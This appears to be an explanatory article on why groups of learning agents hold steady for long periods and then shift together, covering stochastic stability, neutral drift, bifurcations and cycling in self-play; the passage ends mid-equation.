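# Long plateaus and sudden collective shifts among agents that learn from one another

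## Plateaus, equilibria and collective shifts: the basic ideas

Groups of agents that learn from one another sometimes keep nearly the same behavior for a very long time, and then most of them change together within a short period. An agent here is anything that chooses actions and adjusts its choices to their results, such as a trading program, a person or a player in a mathematical model. Ecologists, neuroscientists and cell biologists see similar patterns in the systems they study, and researchers who study learning agents have borrowed much of their mathematics from these fields.

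A group that has held steady for a year may not have settled. A system can look stable for as long as anyone watches while still in a slow transition, as *Nonequilibrium Transient Centers in Continuous-Time Systems* (2026) warns about ecological models, and it may shift later even if nothing outside it changes. A long plateau followed by a sudden shift can also have more ordinary explanations. The new behaviour may have been growing steadily from a tiny start, or something outside the group, such as a software update, may have changed all the agents at once.

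### Why each learner's task keeps changing

A program learning which of two slot machines pays better faces a problem that doesn't change as it learns. It can try both, keep a running estimate of what each is worth, and shift its policy (the probability it gives to each action) towards the better one. Q-learning, one of the oldest trial-and-error learning methods, works roughly like this, and a single Q-learner provably reaches the best policy under modest conditions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI agents can fail, notes that this proof no longer applies when several Q-learners face each other, and that their policies can then cycle.

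The proof assumes that the environment does not change. For an agent among other learners, the environment includes those learners, which are changing too. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) traces most of the field's difficulty to this. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states precisely that an agent's expected return can change while its own policy and the rules of the game stay the same, because another agent has updated. Many systems nevertheless use independent learners, agents that each learn from their own rewards and treat the others as part of the environment. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) calls the resulting difficulty by its usual name, the "moving target problem".

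### Three small games

Most of what researchers have established about learning groups comes from games small enough to show in a table. In the tables below, rows are the agent's actions and columns are its partner's. Each cell gives the agent's payoff first.

The prisoner's dilemma sets private gain against joint gain:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

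Defecting pays 2 more than cooperating if the partner cooperates, and 1 more if the partner defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium (a combination of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own), although both players would earn more from mutual cooperation. Each agent faces a moving target because its earnings can change even when its own policy doesn't. An agent that always cooperates earns an average of 2.7 a round with a partner who cooperates nine times in ten, but 0.3 with a partner who cooperates one time in ten.

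A coordination game has no such conflict. Two drivers who meet on a road must pick the same side:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, and the payoffs favour neither. Whichever side a group keeps to is a convention, which each member follows because the others do.

In rock-paper-scissors, one player's gain is the other's loss:

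| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Paper | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Scissors | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the only Nash equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time, but learners may not find it. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the game as its example. If one agent leans towards paper, the other learns to play scissors. The first then reacts to the scissors, and the two may keep adapting to each other indefinitely.

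### A ball in a landscape

*Dynamical properties and mechanisms of metastability* (Rossi, Budzinski and colleagues, 2023) explains the vocabulary of stability using a ball rolling in a landscape of two wells separated by a hill. For a learning group, the ball's position can represent the joint state, which consists of every agent's policy and anything else the agents' learning rules keep in memory.

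Friction brings the ball to rest at the bottom of one of the wells. Each bottom is an equilibrium, a joint state that the learning process does not leave unless something disturbs it. The top of the hill is also an equilibrium, since a ball balanced exactly there stays there, but it is unstable because the slightest nudge sends the ball down. A well's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the ball ends up in that well. In a large group playing the coordination game, the bottoms of the two wells are everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right. If a share p of the group drives on the left, driving on the left earns p on average and driving on the right earns 1 − p. The two are equal when the group is evenly split, so that is the top of the hill.

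Now suppose that something keeps kicking the ball at random. In a learning group, the kicks come from exploration, when agents try actions that look inferior, and from chance in which agents meet. The ball jitters near the bottom of its well, perhaps for a very long time, until a run of kicks carries it over the hill. The well is then a metastable state, one that looks like an equilibrium for a long time but that the process eventually leaves. Rossi and colleagues' short definition is "long-lived but transient". The time the ball spends in the well is the dwell time, and weaker kicks make it longer.

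Kicks move the ball, whereas a bifurcation reshapes the ground. It is the point at which a small change in a parameter creates, destroys or destabilises an equilibrium. Koch and Nandan (2026), in *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems*, start from the simplest case, in which a state x changes at the rate

dx/dt = μ + x².

When the parameter μ is negative, there are two equilibria, a stable one at x = −√(−μ) and an unstable one at x = +√(−μ). As μ rises, they move closer together, merge at μ = 0, and then disappear. When μ is slightly above zero, motion near x = 0 is still extremely slow because the speed there is only about μ. Koch and Nandan call this slow region a ghost of the vanished equilibrium. Integrating the equation gives a total passage time of π/√μ, which is about 31 time units for μ = 0.01 and 314 for μ = 0.0001. A group can therefore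 stay near a former equilibrium for a long time even though it is not trapped in a well and has no hill to cross.

The terms "plateau" and "collective shift" describe only what an observer records. A plateau is a long period in which the measured behaviour of a group hardly changes, whatever the reason. A true equilibrium, a metastable state and a ghost can all produce the same plateau. A collective shift is a change of behaviour by most of the group that takes much less time than the plateau before it.

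A ball rolling downhill on a landscape cannot represent every group of learners. Rock-paper-scissors learners, for example, can go from mostly rock to mostly paper to mostly scissors and back to rock. To follow that cycle, the ball would have to roll downhill the whole way and end at the height where it started, which is impossible. Learning groups can therefore show long rests and quick changes that the ball cannot.

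A popular name for the pattern, "punctuated equilibrium", comes from palaeontology. In *Punctuated Equilibria* (1972), Eldredge and Gould argued that species mostly stay as they are and that new ones arise quickly in small isolated populations. Applied to other systems, the phrase describes the pattern but not its cause. In a 2024 review, *The many ways toward punctuated evolution*, Duran-Nebreda, Vidiella and colleagues, including Eldredge, recommend using "punctuated evolution" for the pattern alone, to keep it distinct from the cause.

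### Five routes to the pattern

At least five mechanisms can hold a group on a plateau and then move it quickly.

- Chance escape: random variation in what the agents do eventually carries the group out of a metastable state, after a wait that can be very long if the variation is rare or weak.
- Cycling: each adjustment by one agent gives another a reason to adjust, and the group circulates, slowing down near some states and hurrying between them.
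- Slow hidden change: something that does not show in behaviour, such as an agent's stored estimate for an action it hardly ever tries, creeps along until the behaviour turns.
- A parameter crossing a bifurcation: payoffs, the amount of exploration or some other condition drifts until the equilibrium that held the group disappears or becomes unstable.
- A push by a minority: a few members who never adapt show one behaviour so steadily that some of the others do better by joining them, and each one who joins can tip the next.

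The hidden-change route is the least intuitive. Goll and colleagues describe a case in which two independent Q-learners played the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above and seemed to have settled on mutual cooperation, but the cooperation collapsed after about two million steps. An agent updates its estimate of an action's value only when it takes that action, so the estimate for a neglected action can be far out of date while the policy barely changes.

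Other fields classify sudden shifts differently. In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) sort abrupt climate changes by whether they come from a bifurcation, from noise, or from a condition changing too fast. In the last case, the well still exists but moves faster than the ball can follow. A group of learners might fail in the same way if their payoffs change faster than they can learn.

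Several of these routes can also occur in one system. In *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes* (2026), players choose positions on a line to compete for a resource. Independent Q-learners in this game go through a bifurcation as the players' reach passes a critical value, and when there are three players with a short reach, they cycle persistently. This is good evidence that both bifurcations and persistent cycles occur among simple learners. It is weaker evidence for the full pattern of long plateaus and sudden shifts, because a bifurcation diagram shows where players end up at each fixed reach but not how long they rest before moving.

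Experiments can separate the routes to some extent. If an experimenter restarts the same group many times from the same state, chance escape should give widely scattered dwell times, while cycling and hidden change should give more regular ones. If a bifurcation causes the shift, its timing should depend on when the experimenter moves the parameter, and holding the parameter still should prevent it. If a committed minority causes the shift, removing those members should prevent it. The best control for a shared outside cause is a set of similar agents that never interact. If they shift at the same moment, learning from one another contributed little to the shift. Researchers can seldom run any of these experiments when they have only records of deployed systems.

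### Steady growth from a tiny start

Ordinary growth needs none of the five routes. Evolutionary game theory usually describes it with the replicator equation. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), a behaviour's share in the next step equals its present share times its payoff, divided by the group's average payoff. Behaviours with above-average payoffs gain share, and those with below-average payoffs lose it. The rule fits genes, and it fits imitation equally well if agents copy behaviours with higher payoffs.

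Take two behaviours, a new one A with share x and an old one B with share 1 − x, and write W for payoffs. Dividing the rule for A by the rule for B removes the average payoff:

x′ / (1 − x′) = [x / (1 − x)] × (W_A / W_B).

The fraction x / (1 − x) is the odds of A. Each step multiplies the odds by the payoff ratio, so the logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount every step for as long as the ratio stays constant. Call that amount the advantage. An advantage of 0.05 means that A pays about 5% more than B. If one agent in a million starts with A, the share grows like this:

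| Step | Share of A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 0.015% |
| 184 | 1% |
| 232 | 10% |
| 276 | 50% |
| 320 | 90% |
| 368 | 99% |

A needs about 184 steps to reach 1% and about 184 more to go from there to 99%. On an ordinary chart, the first half looks like a plateau, and the rise from 10% to 90% takes only 88 steps. But A's share doubles about every 14 steps from the start until A is common, so nothing was metastable and nothing special happened at step 184. Ellipse's *Punctuated evolution*, a popular account of the research behind that term, mentions coronavirus variants that seem to appear suddenly, although they arise through mutation, as milder variants do.

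Plotting the log-odds distinguishes steady growth, which gives a straight line, from a group that waits in a metastable state and then leaves it, which gives a flat line with a bend. But the early part of the line may be missing from the data. Someone who samples a thousand agents at a time will probably find no case of A for most of the first 140 steps, and the log-odds can't be plotted when the count is zero.

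A second check is whether the new behaviour has a higher payoff while it is still rare. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector among cooperators gets 5 while they get 3, so defection can grow from any start, however small. (The advantage changes as defection spreads, so the log-odds line bends a little.) In the coordination game, a lone driver on the right among drivers on the left gets nothing, so the new behaviour dies out under replicator growth. Steady growth therefore cannot explain how a group abandons an established convention of this kind, because something else has to bring the new behaviour past the halfway point first.

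### When the measure makes the cliff

Even a gradual change can look abrupt if the measure is coarse. Someone who checks the group in the table only every 200 steps records almost nothing, then 2%, then 99.8%. Someone who counts the group as converted once 90% have changed records "no" for 320 steps and "yes" after that. Requiring unanimity has a similar effect. If ten agents choose independently and each picks A with probability 0.5, all ten agree on A in about 0.1% of rounds. If the probability rises to 0.95, they do so in about 60% of rounds.

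Researchers have debated this effect mainly in single AI models, whose abilities sometimes seem to jump as the models grow. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how applying a pass mark to a smooth underlying score produces an apparent jump. It recommends using a continuous score, separating easy cases from hard ones, and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, says the effect accounts for some of the reported jumps but not all, because some transitions stay sharp in continuous measures taken during a single training run. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested this on models trained to add numbers. Separate training runs fell into two clusters under the pass/fail score, and they still did when the researchers measured continuous error instead.

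Averages can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making abrupt shifts look gradual. If a hundred separate groups each shift abruptly but at different times, their mean rises smoothly. To tell whether the shifts were abrupt, researchers need to measure the share of each behaviour in each group, at intervals much shorter than the shift itself.

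## Evolutionary models in which rare mistakes end a stable period

Mistakes can end an established convention, even though an alternative cannot displace it by growing steadily from a tiny start. In the early 1990s, a few game theorists modeled groups whose members nearly always choose the best action against the others' recent play, but occasionally choose something else through inattention or curiosity. Such a group keeps a convention for a long time and then drops it abruptly, and the models give a formula for how long the convention lasts.

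### Errors that coincide

Foster and Young (1990) introduced the central concept, stochastic stability, in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*. Biologists at the time usually judged a strategy's stability by asking whether a small group of mutants could spread once everyone else followed it. Foster and Young instead considered a system under constant random shocks. Shocks that are harmless individually can accumulate, and over a long enough period they move the system between all its equilibria, though it stays much longer in some than in others. A state is stochastically stable if the system still spends a substantial share of its time there as the shocks become vanishingly rare.

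*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies rare mistakes, or mutations, in a finite group where they can occur in every period. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) gives agents less information, so each responds to only part of what others did in the past. In both models, a group that makes very few mistakes typically spends almost all its time at a single convention.

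In a small example, ten agents choose between actions A and B each round. Two agents who match on A earn 2 each, two who match on B earn 1 each, and a mismatch earns nothing. Each agent picks the better reply to the last round's shares, except that with probability e = 0.05 it takes the other action. If a share p of the group played A, A earns 2p on average and B earns 1 − p, so A is the better reply when p exceeds one third.

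Start with everyone on B. Up to three errors in a round change nothing, because the share of A is then at most 30% and everyone returns to B in the next round. Four errors bring the share to 40%, and in the next round the whole group plays A, apart from any fresh errors. Write C(10, k) for the number of ways to pick k agents out of ten. The chance that at least four of them err in the same round is

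P = C(10, 4) e⁴(1 − e)⁶ + C(10, 5) e⁵(1 − e)⁵ + … + e¹⁰ ≈ 0.00103.

The average wait is 1/P, or about 970 rounds. The reverse shift takes about 12 million rounds on average, because seven agents must make mistakes together before the share of A falls below one third.

When e is small, the first term of the sum dominates, so the dwell time grows roughly as 1/eᵏ, where k is the number of errors needed. Halving e to 0.025 makes the wait at B about 14 times as long and the wait at A about 120 times as long, close to the 2⁴ = 16 and 2⁷ = 128 that the rule of thumb gives. Group size has an even stronger effect because it raises k itself:

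| Agents | Errors needed to leave B | Average wait at B (rounds) | Errors needed to leave A | Average wait at A (rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 970 | 7 | 12 million |
| 20 | 7 | 29,000 | 14 | 56 trillion |
| 40 | 14 | 240 million | 27 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 100 | 34 | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 67 | 3 × 10⁶¹ |

At one round a minute, 10 agents would leave B after about 16 hours, 20 agents after three weeks, and 40 agents after more than 450 years.

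Because B is much easier to leave than A, the ten agents spend all but about one round in 12,500 at A, whichever convention they start from. As e shrinks, B's share of the rounds shrinks further, so A is the stochastically stable convention.

The convention favoured in the long run is also the better one here, but it need not be. *History Independent Prediction in Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sandholm, 1998) gives a game in which two players who match on Up earn 5 each and two who match on Down earn 2 each. If one plays Down and the other Up, the Down player earns 4 and the Up player earns nothing. Up is then the better reply only if more than two thirds of the group play it. A group of ten would leave Up after four errors but would leave Down only after seven, so in the long run they would nearly always play Down, even though they would earn more at Up. Economists call Down risk dominant because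 an agent would choose it if it thought its partner equally likely to play either.

In the ten-agent example, the shift takes a single round only because every agent revises its choice every round. Sandholm notes that the main results still hold if each agent revises only occasionally, in which case the shift spreads over several rounds. The chance that a plateau ends is the same in every round, so how long it has lasted does not help predict when it will end.

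### Young's account of punctuated change

Two decades later, Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, applied these models to human customs. In his account, norms persist because each person's best choice depends on what others do, and they can outlast the conditions that once favoured them. Once enough people have switched, the same dependence leads the rest to follow. The historical record then shows long periods without change, interrupted by short bursts in which one norm displaces another. Young calls this punctuated equilibrium, using the term only to describe the pattern.

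Foot binding was a norm in China for many centuries, then disappeared almost entirely within one generation. American retirement illustrates only the persistence. In the early 1960s a change in the law made expected benefits about the same for anyone retiring between 62 and 65, yet retirements still peaked at 65 until well into the 1990s.

Histories like these fit the models but don't confirm the mechanism. Reformers campaigned against foot binding, for example, which is a different cause from independent mistakes that happen to coincide. Young warns that field data seldom isolate the effect of a norm, because correlations mislead and several kinds of feedback operate together. Comparing communities that rarely interact is more informative. If chance decides each community's convention, similar communities should end up with different ones, whereas a shared outside cause should push them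 all toward the same one. Young points to American medicine, where the standard treatment for certain conditions differs markedly between regions even though the procedures cost about the same.

Gallo (2014) tested the error-counting logic in a laboratory experiment that Young describes. Groups of six buyers bargained repeatedly with a computerised seller over 17 units. Before each demand, a buyer saw a random sample of what the seller had recently demanded from that buyer's network neighbours. In theory, a few unusually high demands by the seller can persuade a buyer with a small sample to ask for less, while a buyer with a large sample needs to see many. Groups that contain poorly informed buyers should therefore drift towards worse terms. Every buyer in one network saw eight past demands, while five of the six buyers in another saw only two. Buyers in the first network demanded about 10%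 more over the last ten rounds, as the theory predicts. But each trial lasted only 50 rounds, so the experiment provides evidence about which norm a group forms and almost no evidence about how long that norm lasts.

### Neighbours and small steps

In the ten-agent example, every agent responds to the whole group. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, found that when agents meet only those close to them, the wait for a collective shift is many orders of magnitude shorter for some groups.

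If the agents are instead arranged on a ring, each with two neighbours and the same payoffs as before, an agent with one neighbour on A and one on B earns an average of 1 from A and 0.5 from B, so one neighbour on A is enough to make A the better reply. If everyone is on B and two adjacent agents switch to A by mistake in the same round, each gives the other a reason to stay on A, and the agents on either side join them in the next round. The block grows by two agents a round until everyone is on A. Sandholm points out that the same two errors would be enough to shift a population of a million.

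On a ring of 100 agents with e = 0.05, two adjacent agents err in the same round about once every five rounds. A then spreads to everyone within 49 rounds, if later errors don't set it back. A mixed group of that size would wait 8 × 10¹⁸ rounds for the same shift.

The ring does not help B in this way. An agent whose neighbours are split between A and B prefers A, so any patch of B shrinks from its edges. Sandholm calculates that at least half of the population must err at once to dislodge A. *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* concludes that history largely determines what people do in large groups where anyone may meet anyone, but that evolutionary forces may determine it where each player has only a few neighbours.

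Because escape from B is fast on the ring, however, the plateau is long only if errors are very rare. With one error per million choices, 100 agents make an error only once every 10,000 rounds on average. Once the right pair of errors occurs, the takeover still needs only about 50 rounds, so the long plateau ends in a sudden collective shift. A second shift, back to B, would take too long to observe.

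The speed also depends on A being the better reply to a divided neighbourhood. When all conventions have equal payoffs, the borders between them can stop moving. In an experiment by Centola and Baronchelli (2015), people met in pairs and earned money if both gave the same name to a pictured face. Young shows a typical run for each of two network structures. When anyone could meet anyone, one name had displaced the others by round 24. When each person met only four neighbours on a ring, five local names formed, with contested borders between them.

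Neighbourhoods help because a change can start small and persist. Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability…*, showed more generally that evolution is faster when it can move in small steps between intermediate steady states. Suppose e = 0.01 and a change needs six errors. If all six must coincide, the wait is of the order of 1/e⁶, or a trillion rounds. If the group can settle into a steady state after every second error, each stage takes about 1/e², or 10,000 rounds, and the whole change takes tens of thousands of rounds, even if the group sometimes slips back a stage.

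Reluctance to switch can speed up collective change. An agent that has moved to A by mistake normally switches back immediately. If the penalty for switching back is larger than what the agent would gain in the next round, it stays with A, so mistakes from different rounds can accumulate.

### Variants that spread unseen

A group can also leave a stable state without several errors coinciding, if the first variants to depart from it do as well as the rest. Variants that do equally well can become more or less common by chance alone, which biologists call neutral drift. This drift doesn't change the group's measured behaviour, but it changes how the group would respond to an intruder.

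The prisoner's dilemma gives a clear case when the same two players meet for ten rounds. Tit-for-tat is the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. With the payoffs in the earlier table, the totals over ten rounds for the strategy in each row are:

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-cooperate | Against always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
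| Always-cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Always-defect | 14 | 50 | 10 |

As long as the group contains only the first two strategies, everyone cooperates in every round and earns 30, so nothing prevents always-cooperate from spreading by chance. If its share is y, a lone defector earns 50y + 14(1 − y) = 14 + 36y, which is more than 30 once y exceeds 4/9. Defectors die out below that share and spread quickly above it. Someone who records only the moves sees full cooperation until defectors invade.

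If agents copy one another at random, a larger group lengthens the wait far less than it does when errors must coincide. A variant that starts as one agent in 100 has about one chance in 45 of reaching 45 agents before it disappears. In a group of 1,000, its chance of reaching the same share, 450 agents, is about one in 450, but ten times as many new variants arise, so successful ones appear at the same rate. The time each takes to drift that far grows roughly in proportion to group size, so a tenfold larger group might wait up to ten times as long. For coinciding errors, going from ten agents to 100 multiplied the wait by about 10¹⁶.

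Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, analysed these three strategies in a finite population with rare mutations. They slightly reduced tit-for-tat's payoff because it is more complex, which gives always-cooperate a small edge among cooperators and makes the hidden change somewhat faster than drift alone. The population cycled from defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation and back to defection. In an infinite population without chance, the natural prediction would be defection, because it is the only one of the three that scores strictly higher against itself than the other strategies score against it. In the finite population, however, the time average could be almost entirely tit-for-tat. With the payoffs in the table, tit-for-tat players outperform defectors once their share passes 1/17, and in a small population chance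 can produce that many.

García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and Out of Equilibrium I*, proved that this result is not limited to three hand-picked strategies, at least when players expect the game to continue long enough. Every equilibrium of the repeated game is open to what they call an indirect invasion, in which a neutral variant drifts in and creates an advantage for a second variant that could not have invaded before. Indirect invasions can end defection as well as cooperation. In a group of constant defectors, an agent that defects first but would return a partner's cooperation behaves exactly like the rest, because nobody ever cooperates. If such agents become common, a newcomer who plays tit-for-tat takes turns cooperating with them and earns 25 over ten rounds, while the residents earn 10 among themselves.

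Lindgren's 1991 paper, *Evolutionary Phenomena in Simple Dynamics*, had shown the pattern in a larger simulation long before these proofs. Arthur's *Simple Dynamics with Rich Implications* describes the simulation as a computer tournament with a fixed number of players. Each player follows a strategy, which is a set of instructions for responding to recent moves in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and every strategy plays every other. Strategies that do well replicate, and those that do poorly die out. Copies occasionally mutate, which can give a strategy a longer memory, and players occasionally make mistakes in their moves.

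Lindgren wrote a strategy as a list of replies, one for each possible history. Tit-for-tat needs two entries, "defect after a defection" and "cooperate after a cooperation". The mutation that lengthened the memory was neutral because it repeated the list. The new strategy had four entries but gave the same reply whatever the older move had been, so it behaved exactly like its parent. Later mutations could alter one of the extra entries and produce a strategy that the shorter list could not express. Lindgren's populations went through long periods in which a few strategies dominated, followed by rapid takeovers and sometimes mass extinctions.

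Shannon (1998), in *Generic Behavior in the Lindgren Non-Spatial Model of Iterated Two Player Games*, tested whether punctuated change depends on particular settings by running the model across a wide range of them, and found it in much of that range. Shannon also ran controls, including a neutral version in which only drift operates. The pattern did not appear without adaptation, which indicates that takeovers in this model require selection, although drift can create the conditions for them.

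A plateau can occur without a game. Van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Mitchell (1997), in *Finite Populations Induce Metastability in Evolutionary Search*, studied a population of bit strings that a computer program bred towards a target. They divided each string into blocks and scored it by the number of blocks in which every bit was correct. An incomplete block added nothing to the score, so its bits could change freely. The population's average score stayed level for long stretches while the strings drifted, and jumped when a string happened to complete a block.

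A random eight-bit block has only a 1 in 256 chance of being complete, but a string that completes an extra block spreads quickly. A string with five complete blocks leaves 1.25 times as many copies each generation as strings with four, so in a population of 1,000 its descendants make up half the population after about 31 generations. No string's score depends on what the other strings do, so a long plateau followed by a sudden collective rise is, on its own, weak evidence that a group's members were responding to one another.

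### How far the models reach

Sandholm made the most damaging objection to the first family of models, which is that the shifts they predict can take too long to happen. With the same payoffs as in the ten-agent example, 200 agents and an error rate of 10%, he calculated an average wait at B of 6.6 × 10¹⁸ rounds, or about 200 billion years at one round a second. Sandholm and Pauzner showed that if experiments are rare enough, even a slowly growing group will almost certainly keep its first convention forever. Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, showed more generally how closely a system of ordinary differential equations approximates the random process in large populations. They also bounded the time it takes to leave the neighbourhood of an attractor, a state or set of states towards which the equations lead.

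Sandholm aimed this at economists who wanted to predict which convention would win. A wait of 200 billion years is compatible with a long plateau, but it makes the shift hard to explain. In a large mixed group, independent errors at a low fixed rate can explain a long plateau or a sudden shift, but hardly both. Of the groups in the table above, only those with ten or 20 agents would show a complete plateau and shift to someone observing for a few months.

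Ellison's neighbourhoods and intermediate steps can both shorten the wait for a shift, and members who never adapt would shorten it too by reducing the number of errors needed. A change in payoffs can do the same. Suppose matching on A pays 5 instead of 2. Agents then prefer A once one sixth of the group plays it, so a mixed group of 100 needs 17 errors instead of 34, and the average wait at B drops from 8 × 10¹⁸ rounds to about 100,000. A slow improvement in A could therefore make a chance shift plausible in a large group long before B stopped being an equilibrium. The exact round would still be random, but separate groups facing the same improvement would tend to shift in the same era, and an observer could easily conclude that the cause was purely external.

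The predicted wait also depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose that in one round out of 1,000, a fault in the agents' common data feed or a similar disturbance makes them all choose at random. In that round, 100 agents will almost certainly produce the 34 errors needed to leave B. The wait is then about 1,000 rounds and no longer grows with the size of the group.

Then there is the question of which errors agents make. Young's review describes two standard assumptions. Under the uniform rule, agents err at the same rate whatever the error costs. Under the logit rule, costly errors are rarer. An agent chooses A with probability

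e^(βU_A) / (e^(βU_A) + e^(βU_B)),

where U_A and U_B are the expected payoffs of the two actions, e is here the base of natural logarithms, and a higher β means fewer errors. Set β so that agents err 5% of the time when everyone is on B, the same rate as before. The first errors make A a little less costly, so more agents choose it in the next round. In a large group the share of A rises from 5% to 8% and then 9%, takes several rounds to get through the low teens, and reaches about 94% in the fifteenth round. Under the uniform rule 100 agents would have waited longer than the age of the universe. If the initial error rate is 4%, however, the share of A stops just short of 9% and a large group remains near B for a very long time. Between the two rates lies a bifurcation, at which the equilibrium near B disappears.

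Unequal error rates can change which convention prevails in the long run. If agents at B err at a small rate r and agents at A err at the larger rate √r, the seven errors needed to leave A have a probability of order r^3.5, while the four needed to leave B have a probability of order r⁴. For small r, the group leaves A more readily than B and spends nearly all its time at B. Forecasting which convention will last therefore requires evidence of how the agents actually err. Young asks for such measurements, and for theory that covers error rates that vary or never become small.

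Neutral drift avoids astronomically long waits only if agents drift by copying. Sandholm describes a group that plays the A-and-B game after each player sends one of two messages. At first everyone plays B and ignores the messages. A can get in only after the whole group happens to send the same message, because the reply to the other message then no longer matters and can drift to A. Once it has, a newcomer who sends the unused message and plays A earns 2, while the residents earn 1. But Sandholm's agents choose at random among equally good options without copying anyone, so unanimity among 100 of them is as unlikely as 100 coins landing the same way up, and this wait also grows exponentially with the size of the group.

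Strictly neutral variants may be rare outside the simplest models, because players make mistakes. Tit-for-tat and always-cooperate earn the same only while nobody defects, and after an accidental defection only tit-for-tat retaliates. But rare mistakes create only small differences in payoff, and luck outweighs a relative advantage smaller than about one over the size of the group. Lindgren's players also made mistakes, and their populations still shifted abruptly.

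An experimenter who controls the group can test for hidden drift by inserting a few defectors at intervals during the plateau and counting how many members retaliate. If the count falls while ordinary play stays fully cooperative, the group is losing its defences. If a coincidence of independent errors ends the plateau instead, the test will show no such decline beforehand. Agents that adjust their policies gradually, without copying successful neighbours, may follow different paths in the same repeated game.

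## Cycling in self-play: long stays and fast switches without chance

A group can also stay near one action and then switch quickly when nothing in it is random. In rock-paper-scissors, if a loss lowers a player's score by more than a win raises it, the group spends a while near one action, switches quickly to the action that beats it, and stays there longer than it stayed near the previous one.

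### Orbits that return

Let r, p and s be the shares of a large group that play rock, paper and scissors. Members meet at random, and the payoff is 1 for a win, −b for a loss and 0 for a tie. The average payoff is s − bp for rock, r − bs for paper and p − br for scissors. In the continuous form of the replicator equation, the growth rate of each share is the average payoff of its move minus the average payoff of the whole group.

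The product V = r × p × s tracks where the group is heading. It is largest, at 1/27, when the three shares are equal, and it is zero when any action has vanished. Adding the three growth rates gives

d(ln V)/dt = (1 − b) × [1 − 3(rp + ps + sr)].

The square bracket is zero at equal shares and positive everywhere else. In the ordinary zero-sum game b is 1, so V never changes and the group circles the same closed loop forever. If b is below 1, V rises and the group spirals in to equal shares. If b is above 1, V falls and the group spirals out towards the edge, where at least one action has died out.

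Even a closed loop can contain plateaus if it runs close to the edge. Suppose b = 1 and, of every million agents, one plays paper, one plays scissors and the rest play rock. More than 90% of the group then plays each action in turn for about 23 time units, and an action's share takes about 4 time units to rise from 10% to 90%.

Two learners with separate policies have more room to move, so their path need not be a simple loop. But in zero-sum games that have an equilibrium using every action, almost every path returns as close as one likes to its starting point, infinitely often, a property called recurrence. Piliouras and Shamma proved this in 2014 for replicator dynamics. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) extended the result to a wide family of learning rules, in which each agent maximises its accumulated payoff minus a penalty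 on extreme policies.

The proof first shows that the learning process preserves volume when the state is described by accumulated payoff differences, so a set of starting points cannot shrink to a single resting point. Second, a conserved quantity, which serves as V, keeps the paths from approaching the edge. When no equilibrium uses every action, the learners first abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses and then keep shifting among the rest. They settle only if the game has a single equilibrium, and each player uses only one action in it.

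These learning rules are good by the usual standard. An agent's regret is how much more the best fixed policy would have earned on average than the agent did, and under these rules it shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Play averaged over time also approaches equilibrium, so someone who looked only at long-run averages would conclude that the learners had settled.

The theorems assume that learners adjust continuously. Programs adjust in steps, and each step overshoots the loop a little, so zero-sum learners drift outwards. In *GARIP*, Savcı (2026) trained a program on rock-paper-scissors for 5,000 steps using plain self-play, in which a program learns by playing against its current self. At the end, the two sides could have gained a total of 1.999 out of a possible 2 by switching to their best replies, so each side was playing a single action almost all the time.

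### Stays that double

Now suppose that b = 2 and nearly everyone plays rock. Paper earns 1 against rock, scissors earns −2, and the group's average payoff is close to zero, so paper's share grows at rate 1 and scissors' share shrinks at rate 2. The stay at rock ends when paper becomes common. If that takes time T, scissors' share shrinks by a factor of e²ᵀ in the meantime. Once paper has taken over, scissors wins but grows only at rate 1, so it takes about 2T to recover. Rock shrinks at rate 2 during that time, so the next stay, at scissors, lasts about 4T.

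By the same argument, for any b above 1, each stay lasts about b times as long as the one before. This factor is the rate at which a losing action decays divided by the rate at which a winning one grows.

If a stay means the time that one action has more than 90% of the group, a fuller calculation for b = 2 makes each stay twice the previous one plus about 0.9. Starting from a stay of 10 time units, the sequence runs:

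| Action | Length of stay | Share of the next action as the stay begins |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Paper | 21 | 9 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Scissors | 43 | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Rock | 87 | 3 × 10⁻³⁹ |
| Paper | 174 | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁷ |

The tenth stay would last about 5,600 time units, but the switches do not lengthen. The incoming action always takes about 3 time units to go from 10% to 90%.

The stays lengthen because the replicator equation has a perfect memory. Integrating it over time gives

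ln(r/p) now = ln(r/p) at the start + t × (rock's payoff − paper's payoff),

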